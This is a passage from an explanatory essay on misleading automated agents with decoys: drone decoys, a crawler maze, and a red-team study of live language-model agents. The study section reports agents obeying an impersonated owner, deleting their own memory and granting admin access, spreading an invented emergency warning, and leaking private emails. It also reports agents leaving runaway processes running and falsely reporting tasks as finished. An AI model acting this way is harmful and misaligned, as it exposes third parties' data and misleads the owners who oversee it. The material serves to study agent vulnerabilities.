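Russia has sent cheap unarmed drones into Ukraine alongside armed ones, so that the defenders use up ammunition on the decoys and struggle to pick out the real attack. Unlike the target in the false-alarm game, the defenders can run out of ammunition, and they face a rival who sends real attacks as well as decoys.

An example with invented numbers shows why the limited supply matters. A defender has 20 missiles that never miss. The attacker sends ten armed drones, each able to do $2 million of damage, and the defender shoots them all down. The next time, the attacker adds 30 decoys that look the same on radar and cost $5,000 each, or $150,000 in total. The defender can now hit only half of the 40 targets, so on average five armed drones get through and do $10 million of damage.

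The defender would suffer the same damage if the missiles were free, so the common comparison between the price of a missile and the price of the decoy it destroys doesn't account for any of this loss. A way of identifying decoys would also help without being nearly perfect, although the price comparison suggests otherwise. A sensor that ruled out just 20 of the 30 decoys would leave 20 targets for 20 missiles, and no armed drone would get through. A gun with plenty of cheap ammunition would also help, because the defender would have enough shots for all the targets.

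As in the higher-stakes version of the false-alarm game, the defender may be right to fire even if it knows that three in four targets are fake, because a one in four chance of preventing $2 million of damage is worth $500,000.

Decoy drones provide limited evidence about AI agents because people make many of the decisions. Software usually detects and tracks incoming objects and may recommend which to shoot first, while a crew decides whether to fire. Some short-range guns can fire by themselves once a crew has switched them to automatic. When a decoy draws a missile, the software, the crew or neither may therefore be at fault. To draw conclusions about automated decisions from a raid, researchers would need a record of what the software recommended and how often the crew overruled it.

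### Mazes for web crawlers

Website owners use a similar trick against crawlers, programs that download pages by following links. AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training their models, and some owners object to this or to the load on their servers. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for other firms, introduced AI Labyrinth, a tool that adds links human visitors cannot see. A crawler that follows them reaches generated pages with more such links.

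The maze resembles the endless folders that Mantis offered to attacking agents, except that it gives the crawler no instructions. An ordinary crawler follows a rule, such as visiting every link it has not yet seen, without judging what a page is worth. The maze exploits this way of allocating requests by supplying new links for as long as the rule applies. It also helps identify bots, because a visitor that goes several pages deep is unlikely to be a person.

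The number of generated pages a crawler downloads is a poor measure of the harm to the crawler's owner. Suppose a site has 2,000 real pages and a crawler makes at most 10,000 requests to any one site. It could download every real page and then waste 8,000 requests in the maze, which would use up its time without protecting any text. If the limit were 1,000 requests and half went into the maze, the crawler would get only 500 real pages. The maze would then waste fewer requests but protect more text. To measure the effect, the site's owner would need to compare how many real pages similar crawlers take with the maze on and off.

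A maze also uses its owner's resources. If the server generates each page on request, every wasted request takes computing time on both sides. Generating pages in advance and reusing them reduces the server's work, but a crawler can more easily recognise repeated pages.

### Live agents with email and a chat server

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six language-model agents that ran around the clock. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, and it could send email, chat on Discord and run commands. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The resulting paper, *Agents of Chaos*, documents eleven cases and five further attempts that failed. Its setup was unusually permissive. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant whose security advice is to keep strangers away from the agent's chat channels.

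In one case, someone who did not own the agents tried four ways of trapping them in a loop. The person first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The person then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check changed the file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources, but left the two programs running.

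In the third attempt, Ash had to start a conversation with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two, but sorted out the confusion in about six minutes. In the fourth attempt, both agents had to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a new question. They went on, without being asked, to design a system for coordinating agents.

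The February version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the last conversation ran for nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens. The revised version, which links to the logs, reports that it lasted about an hour, after which the agents switched off the scheduled tasks that kept it going. The correction matters because the case is no longer an example of agents that could not stop. Even 60,000 tokens is modest, since cost-inflation attacks in controlled tests used about that many on a single question. The paper also concludes that all four attempts consumed a disproportionate amount of computing, but Ash's sensible three-minute check does not fit that conclusion.

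Most of this waste came from following a stranger's requests rather than from a false signal. Flux did act on a false belief, but nobody had planted it. An earlier incident was closer to a false alarm. The agents' human owner saw them replying to each other, mistook it for an endless loop and shut Flux down in a panic. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages.

Another researcher, Natalie, asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. Again, nothing in her messages had to be false. The limit was probably in the email software, since 100 MB is only 0.5% of each agent's 20 GB of storage. The agents did not tell the owner about the growing storage use.

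### A borrowed name and an invented emergency

Impersonation did more damage. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. There, Ash accepted the researcher as Chris, followed orders to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access.

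The two attempts come close to a controlled comparison because the agent, the false name and the aim were the same. Ash obeyed only in the new channel, so the fault lay in its belief about who was speaking, not in its goal of obeying Chris. However, Ash could see the account's history and its own earlier suspicion of that person only in the old channel. Testing a stranger who used the false name there without having aroused suspicion would show which of these had protected Ash. The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would work on Discord but not on services without such an ID.

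Natalie later posed as Chris again and invented an emergency, telling Ash that a person called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. She told Ash to warn everyone it could. It emailed all its contacts and tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but a temporary suspension blocked the post. Within minutes, members of the laboratory were asking Natalie about the message.

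This is the paper's clearest fabricated threat. It took up the agent's effort and the time of the people who received its emails. But Natalie gave Ash a false danger, a false identity and a direct order together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Emergence AI's forged memo is a cleaner test because it described a threat and left the agents to choose a response. A useful follow-up would send Ash the same warning from a stranger, without the order to spread it.

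Researchers also invented deadlines when asking agents for private information. One of them, Aditya, complained to the agent Ash about a lost email, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him the details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. He told another agent, Jarvis, that he had a project deadline, and it gave him emails that contained a bank account number and medical details. These cases are not diversions, because the agents disclosed too much rather than wasting effort. The urgency may have made little difference, since the agents were often compliant anyway and nobody made the same requests without a deadline.

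The agents resisted other false claims. One researcher emailed Doug and Mira, the two agents on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But they checked the story by asking Andy's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true, so they would also have refused a real owner who had lost his accounts. They then took each other's agreement as further confirmation.

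The paper shows that these failures are possible, which was its stated aim, but not how often they happen. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the paper does not record every failed attempt. The agents also had no business competitors, so nobody gained a customer or a contract when Ash spent time on false warnings.

### Why a diverted agent is hard to detect

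Coscia's is the clearest case here of one party deliberately misleading other firms' automated agents and profiting from it. None of the court cases, news reports and tests described here shows a company doing the same to a rival's language-model agent. Manheim thought that failures between competing systems were already occurring "largely unnoticed". The lack of known cases is equally consistent with such diversions going unnoticed and with their being rare.

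Investigators could catch Coscia because an exchange records every order and the account that placed it. These records let John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, compare him with everyone else. Most traders used orders of roughly one size and cancelled them at one rate, whereas Coscia used two sizes with completely different cancellation rates. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average completed trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64. No similar central record exists for the web pages, emails and search results that a language-model agent reads. Having the best records may partly explain why markets have the longest history of documented cases.

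Even with complete records, a false signal can look like an ordinary one, because honest traders also cancel orders when prices change. The defendants in a case against an energy trading firm argued that nobody could distinguish their orders from genuine ones or from those of similar traders. The CFTC agreed to drop that case permanently in December 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*. The agreement does not establish that the defendants were right. In the case against Coscia, prosecutors had testimony from the man who wrote his programs. If a company put misleading prices on its website, a rival whose agent read them would have no such witness, and the company could call the page a mistake or a test.

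The victim may not notice any loss. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* repeatedly answered the same emails early on because their instructions did not tell them when to stop. An owner who sees an agent wasting effort will therefore suspect poor instructions or a flaw in the model before a competitor. The agent's account may not help, since several of those agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. If the agent completes its task, the only trace may be a larger bill. A company that discovers the cause also has a reason to keep quiet, because other rivals would learn from the disclosure what works.

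A company that suspects a website could send it two copies of its agent with the same task, one from the company's usual network address and one from an address not linked to the company. If only the first copy kept hitting dead ends over many visits, the site would appear to be treating the company's agent differently. Websites vary their pages by location and customer for ordinary commercial reasons, so the company would have to rule those out. The test would also miss a false signal that the site showed to every visitor.
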